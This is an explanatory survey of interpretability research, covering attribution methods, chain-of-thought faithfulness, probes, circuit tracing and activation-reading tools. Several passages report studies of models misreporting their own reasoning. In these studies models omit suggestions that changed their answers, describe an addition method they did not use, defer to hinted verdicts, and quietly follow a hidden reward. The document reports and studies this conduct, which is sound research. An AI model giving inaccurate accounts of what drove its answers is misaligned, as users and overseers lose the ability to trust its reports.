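The faithfulness test measured how quickly the original output became improbable as prompt sentences were deleted one after another, starting with the highest-scoring. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons, with average improvements of 11% on two datasets and 16% on the third. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185, but such a consistent result is good evidence that direct scoring overlooks parts of the prompt that matter.

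The deletion tests measure a change in output but do not check the route by which the input caused it. If deleting the payment history makes "refuse" less probable, a high score for P1 passes the test whether the influence ran through M or bypassed it. To test the route, an analyst has to change M while keeping the payment history fixed, then change the payment history while keeping M fixed.

A saliency map can correctly identify a token that influenced the output without helping the reader understand the decision, because the token may have no meaning of its own. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, a 2026 study of reasoning models, found many of the highest attribution scores on whitespace and delimiters. An indentation token was in the top 5% of scores in 29.5% of its appearances. Indentation doesn't describe the problem, so any information it passes on must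 be in the internal values that the model computed at that position. In one example, an intervention at such a token changed the output.

Newer methods do better on deletion tests. In one such test of a Qwen model on 13 tasks, DeltaTrace had the best score on ten. An earlier method, FlashTrace, beat it on the three that asked the model to look up several different keys in a long text, but not on the three that asked for several values of a single key. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies backward tracing to agents that work over many turns of conversation, where direct scoring often stops at an intermediate turn and misses the original source. Tracing also helped when the base method only compared the meaning of texts and had no access to the model's internals, raising the proportion of sources found on one dataset from 39.8% to 76.5%. Finding the right source is useful for an audit, but a method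 can evidently do much of this by comparing texts, so success is weak evidence about how the model used the source.

### The 2019 dispute over attention weights

One of CAGE's base methods multiplies Integrated Gradients by attention weights. Researchers have disputed whether these weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied an older type of language network with a single attention layer. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradient scores averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. For one scathing review, the original weights fell mostly on "waste", but replacing them with weights that emphasised "was" produced practically the same prediction. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible, so a heatmap of the original weights was misleading.

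Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but rejected the argument from replaced weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and chosen new ones separately for each review, so they had not shown that any trained network would use those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks that made the same predictions with different weights, though these differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. They then used both the original and alternative weights to guide a simpler network that reads each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternatives, but on one medical task the two sets did equally well. In their view, attention provides an explanation but should not be expected to provide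 the only one.

The replaced weights show that different attention weights can produce the same prediction, but not that the network's original weights played no part in its computation. Jain and Wallace were still right to reject the usual reading of such a heatmap, because a large weight on "waste" does not establish that the model needed that word to make its prediction. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side settled the debate.

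### Which steps led to which

CAGE traces credit back to the prompt, but a developer may want to know how the written steps depend on one another. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divide the prompt and response into units, remove units, and record the probability of every later unit. They then fit

log P(unit t) ≈ γ + Σ βₛ × (1 if earlier unit s is present, 0 if not)

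where βₛ is the score of unit s for unit t. By default their method, AttriCoT, removes one unit at a time. Unless the fit includes an optional penalty on large scores, each score is then just the fall in log-probability when that unit is missing, which makes the method a form of occlusion for every pair of steps. One run gives the probabilities of all later units, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the length of the response.

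To compare methods, Wei and colleagues removed the highest-ranked units and measured how far the probability of later units fell. With a Llama model on school maths problems, AttriCoT scored 231 and its closest competitor 196. When the model ranked the steps itself, the score was 89, or 107 if it was first given a worked example. AttriCoT beat its competitors in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The test favours AttriCoT because both remove units and measure the change in probability. Removing single units also misses repetition. If a response states a subtotal twice, deleting either copy may change nothing, just as removing one of two bad factors may not lift the penalty that either could trigger. Wei and colleagues say they do not address the model's internal mechanisms.

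In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had the model rewrite the rest of a response 50 times from each step and counted how often it reached the same final answer. They called a step consequential if it clearly changed that proportion by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry problem, two sentences in which the model wondered whether it had made an error looked equally important. One had no effect on the proportion, while the other exposed a wrong sign and raised it from about 52% to 94%.

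Only 1.8% of the steps a small Qwen model wrote were consequential, and other language models could rarely identify them by reading the text. Even models trained to identify them did poorly when the final answer was correct.

The two measures can disagree without either being wrong, because AttriCoT measures how far later text depends on a step that is already there, while Du and colleagues measure whether writing the step changed the response's likely outcome. Suppose a response has to work out a subtotal that the model would always get right. Restarting before that step changes nothing, so the step is not consequential by Du and colleagues' measure, but deleting it from the finished response could make the next line much less probable.

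### A document that helped although the model failed the sub-question

A model may also use an intermediate fact that it cannot state when asked. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave models two documents and a question that needed both. For example, one document said that Shirley Temple played Corliss Archer in a film, and the other gave the government post she later held. The researchers asked what post the woman who played Corliss Archer had held and, separately, who had played the part.

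Gemma 3, a model from Google, sometimes answered a whole question correctly but failed the first part when it was asked separately. This happened in 33% of the cases where it answered the whole question correctly when the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language. In English the figure was 12%. The model still seems to have used the first document in these cases. When the researchers erased words from the documents and measured the effect on the correct answer, the first document received at least a third of the attribution. Adding documents on similar topics also hurt these answers more than adding unrelated ones.

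The attribution is good evidence against the suspicion, but it is less surprising than it looks because Meng and colleagues had already discarded every question that the models could answer without one of the documents. The first document therefore had to contribute something, though the scores do not show what. The model may have identified Shirley Temple internally and failed only to produce her name in an acceptable form, or it may have used the first document's general topic to find the right passage in the second.

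### Written reasoning as evidence

Text that a model writes before its answer can affect the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often it does. They took correct solutions by a small Gemma model, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The error reached the final answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. Because they had used different kinds of error on different datasets, they also ran matched tests. Errors in words reached the answer in only 6.5% of cases on school maths, while wrong numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on difficult arithmetic. The model depended more on the text when the task was harder for it.

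Jia and Mu conclude that on easy tasks the model ignores its own written reasoning, but their experiment does not establish this. The original question and the earlier steps were still in the model's input, so the model could have recovered from a planted error even if it had relied on the correct step the first time. They acknowledge that their test measures how the text affects the answer and does not show whether the text describes the computation that produced the answer.

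Other measurements suggest that researchers have underestimated how much models need to write out their reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) note in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that most published comparisons ask a model for a direct answer, but many models write out their reasoning anyway. For the most accurate of 36 models, written reasoning added 2.7 percentage points over answers requested this way. The gain was 16.0 points over answers that the researchers began for the model and cut off after a few words.

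Yet a model can write at length when the answer is practically settled. Du and colleagues gave a small Qwen model stories whose authors most readers had judged to be in the wrong, and asked it for a verdict. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one step that noticeably changed the chance of the model finding the author not in the wrong. When the prompt suggested that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time and only 15% of the responses contained such a step, though the reasoning still looked like deliberation.

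The intermediate steps a language model writes out are evidence of how it reached its answer, but not a record of it. They can omit information the model used and include information it did not use. They can still point to a fact the model used, and an analyst can test them by changing a step and letting the model continue.

### Asking a model what it relied on

A bank could ask the model which information its answer depended on. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, object that this is circular, since the explanation comes from the same process it is supposed to explain. The objection is fair if nobody checks the explanation, but the bank can easily check it by removing the information and seeing whether the answer changes.

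Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, did this with eleven leading models. They added a user's suggested answer to each of 1,708 questions and told the models to end with a line naming any information their answer depended on. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it, but at most once in four attempts without it. It counted as non-influential if the model rejected it, or gave the same answer at least three times out of four anyway. The table shows the error rates for seven of the models:

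| Model | Influential suggestions the model omitted | Non-influential suggestions the model named |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 3% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 83% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 29% | 65% |

If a model named the suggestion at random, the two rates would add up to 100%. GPT-5.5 did best, with a total of 68%, and most of the others did about as well as guessing. The suggestions seldom changed an answer, so each omission rate is based on 126 to 396 cases. Still, a user who reads that an answer relied on nothing in the prompt has little reason to believe that claim.

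Training can improve these reports. Zhou and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on its own answers, with only the final line corrected to match the result of the removal test. On a smaller set of questions, the model's omission rate fell from 100% to 14%, while its rate of false attributions rose from 1% to 14%. When the model was instead trained to report the influence in its reasoning, it did so for 80% of the influential suggestions but reported none of them in the final line, which is the part a user sees.

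Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the trained model observes its own workings. It may have learned to recognise the kinds of question on which a suggestion tends to change its answer. Its reports would then describe its behaviour accurately without showing how it reaches an answer. The removal test has the same limit. If a suggestion reinforces an answer that the model would have given anyway, the test classes the suggestion as non-influential, even if the model used it. Researchers have to examine the model's internal values to find out whether it used the suggestion, whether it adds numbers by the method given in its written explanation, or whether it picks a rhyme before writing the line.

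## Evidence from inside the model

A saliency map of the corridor agent's final frame cannot show which colour of key the agent saw, because that information is in its memory state m. Someone with access to the network could read m, or change it and see whether the agent then chose the other door. In a real network, such information is usually encoded as a pattern across many unlabelled activations, so researchers have to find the pattern before they can read or change it.

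### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a given piece of information from a model's activations. To train one, a researcher runs the model on many inputs, records the activations at one place in the network, and labels each record with the fact of interest, such as the colour of the key. A linear probe then learns a list of weights wₖ for each possible answer k and gives that answer the score

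ℓₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of activations. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. Researchers keep probes this simple because a powerful classifier could work out the answer for itself from whatever the activations contain. For the same reason, they often train a second probe on the raw input for comparison.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it. Suppose the corridor agent stores the key's colour in memory but finds its door at step 20 by following the wall beside it. A probe could read the colour perfectly at that step, although the stored colour no longer affects the choice. A probe can also detect something other than what its label describes. If the red door is always on the left, a probe for "red" works equally well on an agent that stores only "left".

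### Changing an activation

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, a researcher changes the activations that carry it and lets the rest of the computation run. The simplest change is ablation, which removes or overwrites a component. The corridor agent goes left if m × p is positive, where p gives the position of the doors. Setting m to 0 makes the product 0, so the agent goes right whichever key it saw. Its choice therefore depends on m, but the ablation does not show what m represents.

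Replacing m is a more specific test. If the researcher copies m from a run with a blue key into a run with a red one, the agent acts as it would have after a blue key. The researcher still has to swap the doors to learn whether m stands for a colour or a direction. Changing the stored colour at step 20 has no effect on the agent that follows the wall.

Both methods can mislead. The memory state is never 0 in ordinary runs, so an ablation that sets it to 0 puts the network in an unfamiliar condition, which may itself cause any damage. An ablation can also miss a component that matters, because if the agent stores the colour twice, removing one copy may change nothing.

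### Planned moves in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, April 2025) used probes and interventions to test whether an agent plans ahead in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent solved 97.3% of new levels, and it solved more of the difficult ones when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps first. This behaviour is consistent with planning, but rules of thumb might also produce it, and the network had no built-in search procedure or model of the game.

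Bush and colleagues guessed that the network stores its plan square by square. For each square, they trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe had five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. They took the correct answers from what the agent did in the rest of the game. The agent's memory has three layers, each with 32 activations per square, so a probe that reads one square in one layer has only 160 weights.

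The table shows the probes' F1 scores on 1,000 new games, averaged over the five answers. F1 combines the share of a probe's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.

| What the probe reads | Agent's moves, one square | Agent's moves, 3 × 3 squares | Box pushes, one square | Box pushes, 3 × 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
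| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The single-square comparison overstates the advantage of the agent's memory, because one square of the board contains almost no information about future moves. The gap is still large with 3 × 3 squares, so the network must have computed most of the prediction before the probe read it.

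To test whether the agent acts on these predictions, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's own weights to the memory, g → g + wₖ, using the weights for "never" on the short route and those for the right direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added weights of similar size from untrained, random probes:

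| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are good evidence that the agent uses the stored directions. The random probes were a necessary control because merely disturbing the memory sent the agent the long way in roughly 30% of cases, and this rate varied greatly from one random probe to another. The 200 levels of each type are 25 designs in eight orientations, so they are less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

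Another experiment shows that a good probe does not guarantee a useful intervention. The researchers tried to make the agent push a box aside in levels that it normally fails because it pushes the box into the entrance of a corridor. The single-square probe reads box directions best in layer 2, but adding its weights there worked no better than adding random weights. The same kind of change worked much better in layer 3. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent checks for conflicts between its plans at or just after layer 2, but did not test this directly.

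### What would have refuted the planning claim

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their claim would have failed if the probes had done no better on the memory than on the raw board, if the stored routes had not improved with extra computation, or if the trained probes had steered the agent no better than random ones.

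A rival hypothesis was that the agent stored a list of actions, such as "left, left, up", to carry out in order. Probes that predicted the action 1 to 10 steps ahead from a whole layer of the memory only slightly outperformed probes that used the raw board. The researchers consider the hypothesis falsified, which is a little strong because a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

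The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since much of it consists of selected examples. In some, the agent first plans to push two boxes to the same target and then redirects one. In five examples where a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, the agent changed its plan in three and ignored the opening in two. A better test used corridors of different lengths, in which the agent had to avoid blocking the entrance. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra steps of standing still when the corridors were shortest and three when they were longest. A search that works back from the far end of the corridor would produce this pattern.

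In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined how an agent of the same type constructs its plan. They found groups of activations, called channels, that store the planned directions in a form that can be read without a probe. Small blocks of weights extend each route square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, while negative values at obstacles cut off dead-end routes. Erasing what the 59 plan channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the plan channels, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

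They also used their account to change the agent's behaviour. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but making the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong enabled it to solve a 40 by 40 level. One level is a small test, and 21 of the 96 channels remain unlabelled. Even so, their account comes much closer to describing how the agent decides than a successful probe does.

A saliency map for one of the agent's moves could highlight the boxes, walls and targets that affected it, and perhaps the squares along the planned route. It could not show that the agent intended to push a particular box left from a particular square ten moves later, because an agent following a rule of thumb might depend on the same squares and produce the same map.

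### Circuit tracing with a substitute model

The Sokoban researchers knew what kind of plan to look for, and the grid told them where to look. Language models offer no such help, and a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, through a substitute that is easier to read. Circuit tracing, as they call the method, has four steps:

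1. Train a substitute for the parts of the network that process each word separately. It has 30 million features, of which only a few are active at once, and people label them by looking at texts that activate them.
2. Run the substitute on one prompt. Add "error nodes" to make up the difference from the original's activations, and copy the original's attention weights.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output, then remove the weak connections. The result is an attribution graph.
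4. Group related features and test the graph by suppressing or activating those groups in the original model.

When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A saliency map over the question would presumably highlight "Dallas" and "capital" whether or not the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

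### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model's second line ended in "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to write the line word by word and find a rhyme at the end.

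They tested this by changing those features. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". They also suppressed both words and activated a feature for "green" at each position in turn, which affected the final word only when they did it at the line break. Activating "rabbit" or "green" there made the line end in that word in 70% of a random sample of 25 poems. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the comparison with "like" earlier in the line, so the planned word influenced the words before it.

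A saliency map for the word "rabbit" would probably highlight "carrot" and "grab it", which is reasonable but consistent with both improvisation and planning. It might also highlight the line break, but it wouldn't show that the model had stored "rabbit" there.

These experiments show that the model planned this rhyme and that similar plans can steer other poems, but not that it always plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the substitute had no features for the planned words or the model had not planned any.

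### Two routes to 95

When the model added 36 and 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

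Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its explanations imitate the human-written ones in its training data. The method it describes gives the right answer for every sum, so checking the model's answers could not show that it uses a different one. A saliency map could not show this either, because both methods depend on all four digits.

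The feature for the memorised fact was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives the correct year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9.

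### What tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They say that even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs are built from a substitute model that does not exactly reproduce the original's activations, and nobody can interpret the error nodes that account for the difference.

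The substitute also copies the attention weights without explaining them, which hides any step where the model selects which earlier words to use. In one example about the opposite of "small", a crucial interaction seemed to run through these weights, and the graph could not show it. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a method for tracing attention too and a study of how substitutes can go wrong, both from July 2025. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions of circuit tracing by researchers at five organisations.

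Interventions reduce the risk that a graph describes only the substitute model, but some are weaker tests than they seem. The researchers held activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that effects before that layer agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output. Some interventions also had to be unnaturally strong. The researchers had to activate the synonym features at six times their usual level to make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite.

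### Asking questions about an activation

Tracing takes a lot of expert work, so researchers have trained language models to describe activations in words. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of added weights, trained to answer questions about that model's activations. The researcher writes a question, such as "What language is this text in?", and inserts the activations at placeholder positions in the prompt.

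The training examples pair activations with questions whose answers are already known. For instance, the activations may come from a conversation in which the user asked for a paradox about quantum mechanics, and the oracle has to describe how the assistant engages the user. In other examples, the oracle predicts nearby text, which needs no human labels. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used about a million examples, and training took only 10 hours on one advanced processor for a model with 8 billion parameters. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a newer recipe that feeds the oracle activations from every layer. Its training data are 37.5% questions about the user, 37.5% text prediction, 20% prediction of the model's responses and 5% prediction of its next reasoning step.

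An oracle may answer from the question instead of the activation. In one test, an oracle asked to explain a model's answer about bypassing electronic locks confidently made up a story about memorable brand names. Several checks help. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment" with the options in both orders, then averaged the results to cancel any preference for the last option. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree often enough. An oracle's stated confidence is little help. The same paper also cites a finding that about half of one set of oracles' free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check.

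Agreement between answers is weak evidence if the oracle makes the same guess each time. A useful control would be to ask the same question about activations from a text where the answer is known to be different. The oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent, because, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out, an activation can contain a concept that the oracle can't put into words.

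### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid asking a question at all. They train two copies of the model together. The first, V, turns an activation h into a short text, and the second, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the average error

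L = E‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that a description is scored by how well the activation can be rebuilt from it, because nobody knows what an activation encodes and so nobody can mark the description as right or wrong. Both copies first train on summaries that another model wrote, which keeps the descriptions readable. At that stage, the rebuilt activations account for 30% to 40% of the variation in the originals, and further training raises this to between 60% and 80%.

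A low error does not prove that a description is true. The two copies could develop a private code, though there is little sign of one, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse. A more serious problem is that V is a large language model, so it might infer "rabbit" from traces of "carrot" and "grab it" in the activation even if the model under study had not. Researchers keep probes simple to avoid this same problem.

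Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on the rabbit couplet with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, so they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then rebuilt activations from both versions of the description and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. The couplet then usually ended in "mouse" or "house", but the intervention succeeded only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

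Adding an activation built from the word "mouse" might just make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the model's activations, the model gave more odd numbers than when they added a random change. The edit did not include a number, so it must have worked through something the model had represented about the reward. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not reappear when the researchers used the public version of the model.

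The descriptions also contain many false statements. Those for the couplet referred to lines that were not in the prompt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked statements about the input text, they found that general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that statements repeated at several neighbouring words were more often true. Deleting a true statement tended to harm the rebuilt activation more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to show whether a particular statement was true. These checks covered only statements about the input text. It is unknown whether they work equally well for statements about what the model was planning or suspected, because there are no known correct answers to compare those with.

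Longer training does not reliably improve the descriptions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether they reveal hidden knowledge, a misleading hint that changed an answer, or a fact the model had made up. Results on all the tests improved early in training, but some later got worse. Using activations from several layers and positions, along with other changes, improved the results and reduced the number of false statements.

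*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises another objection, that even a correct description gives only the content of an activation at one point in the network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their method cannot show which algorithm the model runs. A description at the line break can reveal that the model already represents "rabbit" for later use, but finding how the sound of "grab it" led to that word still requires tracing the connections between features and changing them.

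## Whether two analysts find the same internal explanation

The two teams that disagreed about the Clock and Pizza algorithms may both have measured correctly. To explain a model's behaviour from the inside, an analyst typically looks for a circuit, the connections whose removal changes the output, and then works out what each part computes. At each step, several different answers can pass the usual tests.

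### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. They found 85 circuits in this network that still gave every correct output after they removed the rest of it. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to read the neurons as logic gates whose values match the neurons' activations.

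In another network of the same size, one circuit had 24 such readings. The table translates three of them into words, showing when each neuron counts as 1:

| Neuron | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, left | Not both inputs on | Not both inputs on | Neither input on |
| Layer 1, right | Neither input on | Neither input on | Not both inputs on |
| Layer 2, left | Inputs equal | Both inputs on | Inputs equal |
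| Layer 2, right | Not both inputs on | Exactly one input on | Not both inputs on |
| Output | Opposite of layer 2, left | Copy of layer 2, right | Opposite of layer 2, left |

All three readings give the correct output. More than one reading is possible because an activation is a number, and the analyst has to choose the boundary above which it counts as 1 rather than 0. The left neuron in layer 1 is most active when neither input is on, less active when one is, and least active when both are. With a boundary at −0.003 it stands for "not both", and with a boundary at 0.321 it stands for "neither". Readings 1 and 3 describe the same algorithm but swap the roles of the two neurons in layer 1. Reading 2 describes a different algorithm, in which layer 2 already computes the answer and the output copies it.

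An intervention could help decide between Readings 1 and 2. Suppose the analyst runs the network with one input on and overwrites the left neuron in layer 2 with its value from a run with both inputs off. The output should change from 1 to 0 if Reading 1 is correct and stay at 1 if Reading 2 is correct.

Méloux and colleagues also used a method based on such swaps. They started with a candidate algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps, so that swapping values between runs had the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. This test is stricter, but four of 56 possible formulas still passed it in the network with the 24 readings. In the network with 85 perfect circuits, they tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each formula.

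As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to language models, which are very different from these networks, but they argue that anyone who expects it to disappear at scale should show why.

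A match between a network and an algorithm also means little if the analyst can translate between them with any rule, however complicated. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under reasonable assumptions, such a rule can match any neural network to any algorithm. Most researchers allow only linear rules, so their conclusions depend on the assumption that networks store information linearly.

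### 15,840 analyses of GPT-2

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much this matters when two competent analysts study a real language model with the same software. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. The study varied seven choices: the objective of the circuit search, how connections were removed, the altered sentences that supplied replacement values, the measure of success, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts, and their random sample. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan before the main run.

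One of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. A fixed program turned each of the remaining 7,561 circuits into a statement about where most of it lay (early, middle or late layers) and how large it was. The share of pairs with different statements is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where n_c is the number of analyses that produced statement c and N is 7,561. The result was 73.2%. The most common statement, with 41.1% of the analyses, placed a large circuit in the early layers. The next, with 28.5%, placed a small circuit in the late layers. Two auditors who obtained these results would contradict each other about where the model does the task. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, measured as the connections they share divided by all the connections in either.

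Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size:

| What the comparison holds fixed | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Measure of success | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The last figure averages over circuit sizes with very different results. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections produced the same statement. At each smaller size, from 10 to 2,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed when the statement included the size class. An auditor who found a 2,000-connection circuit would therefore have little reason to expect a colleague's circuit of the same size to produce the same statement.

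In Mahale's study, the discovered circuits disagreed less often than random circuits of the same sizes, on 27.5% of pairs compared with 42.3%. The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale had planned to replicate it on a second model but had not yet done so.

The 73.2% probably overstates how often careful analysts would disagree. About a third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and the smallest circuits were right on about 51% of examples, which is close to guessing if the choice is between two names. An analyst who checked their accuracy would discard these circuits.

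Mahale also proposes a rule for companies that have to file explanations of their systems with a regulator. The company lists the defensible ways of doing the analysis, with a citation for each, and runs them all. It may file a statement only if

π ≥ 1 − α

where π is the share of analyses that produce the most common statement and α is the disagreement the regulator will tolerate. With a tolerance of 20%, π has to be at least 80%, so the GPT-2 statement fails at 41.1%. The regulator does not have to decide which analysis is correct. That makes the rule practical, but a company could raise π by listing fewer options, and methods that share a flaw could agree on a false statement. Passing would show that an explanation is reproducible, which is necessary for an audit but does not make the explanation true.

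Evidence from other models suggests that the instability is not limited to Mahale's set-up. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested three tasks on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama. When they resampled the data and repeated the search, pairs of circuits overlapped by 56% on average. Changing the method could have a larger effect. On a task about choosing a later year, one combination of settings gave a circuit that overlapped by only 8.6% with the most typical one. Some circuits were also poor explanations of the model. On the task with two names, the circuits from one Llama model disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of examples.

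Méloux and colleagues point out that instability can have two causes. One is too little data or rough estimates, which better methods could fix. The other is that several circuits may fit even unlimited data. Their results do not show which cause dominates. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 80%.

### Which neurons turn Scar into Simba

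Researchers often support an internal explanation by changing a selected group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary. One question put to the model was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, but the model first has to identify the main character as Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, which asked only for the main character. The model then answered "Simba".

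Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this kind of change made the answer begin with the intermediate name in 26 of 32 cases. Changing random neurons never affected the answer. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

In many cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. This was more common when the model was less confident, measured by the correct answer's lead in score over the intermediate name. Among the cases in which the full group changed the preference, such pairs existed in 13 of 15 with a lead below 4 and in 4 of 13 with a larger lead. This is plausible, because a smaller change can reverse a narrow preference. But Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and tested only subsets of the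 12 selected neurons, so a confident model could still have alternatives outside that group.

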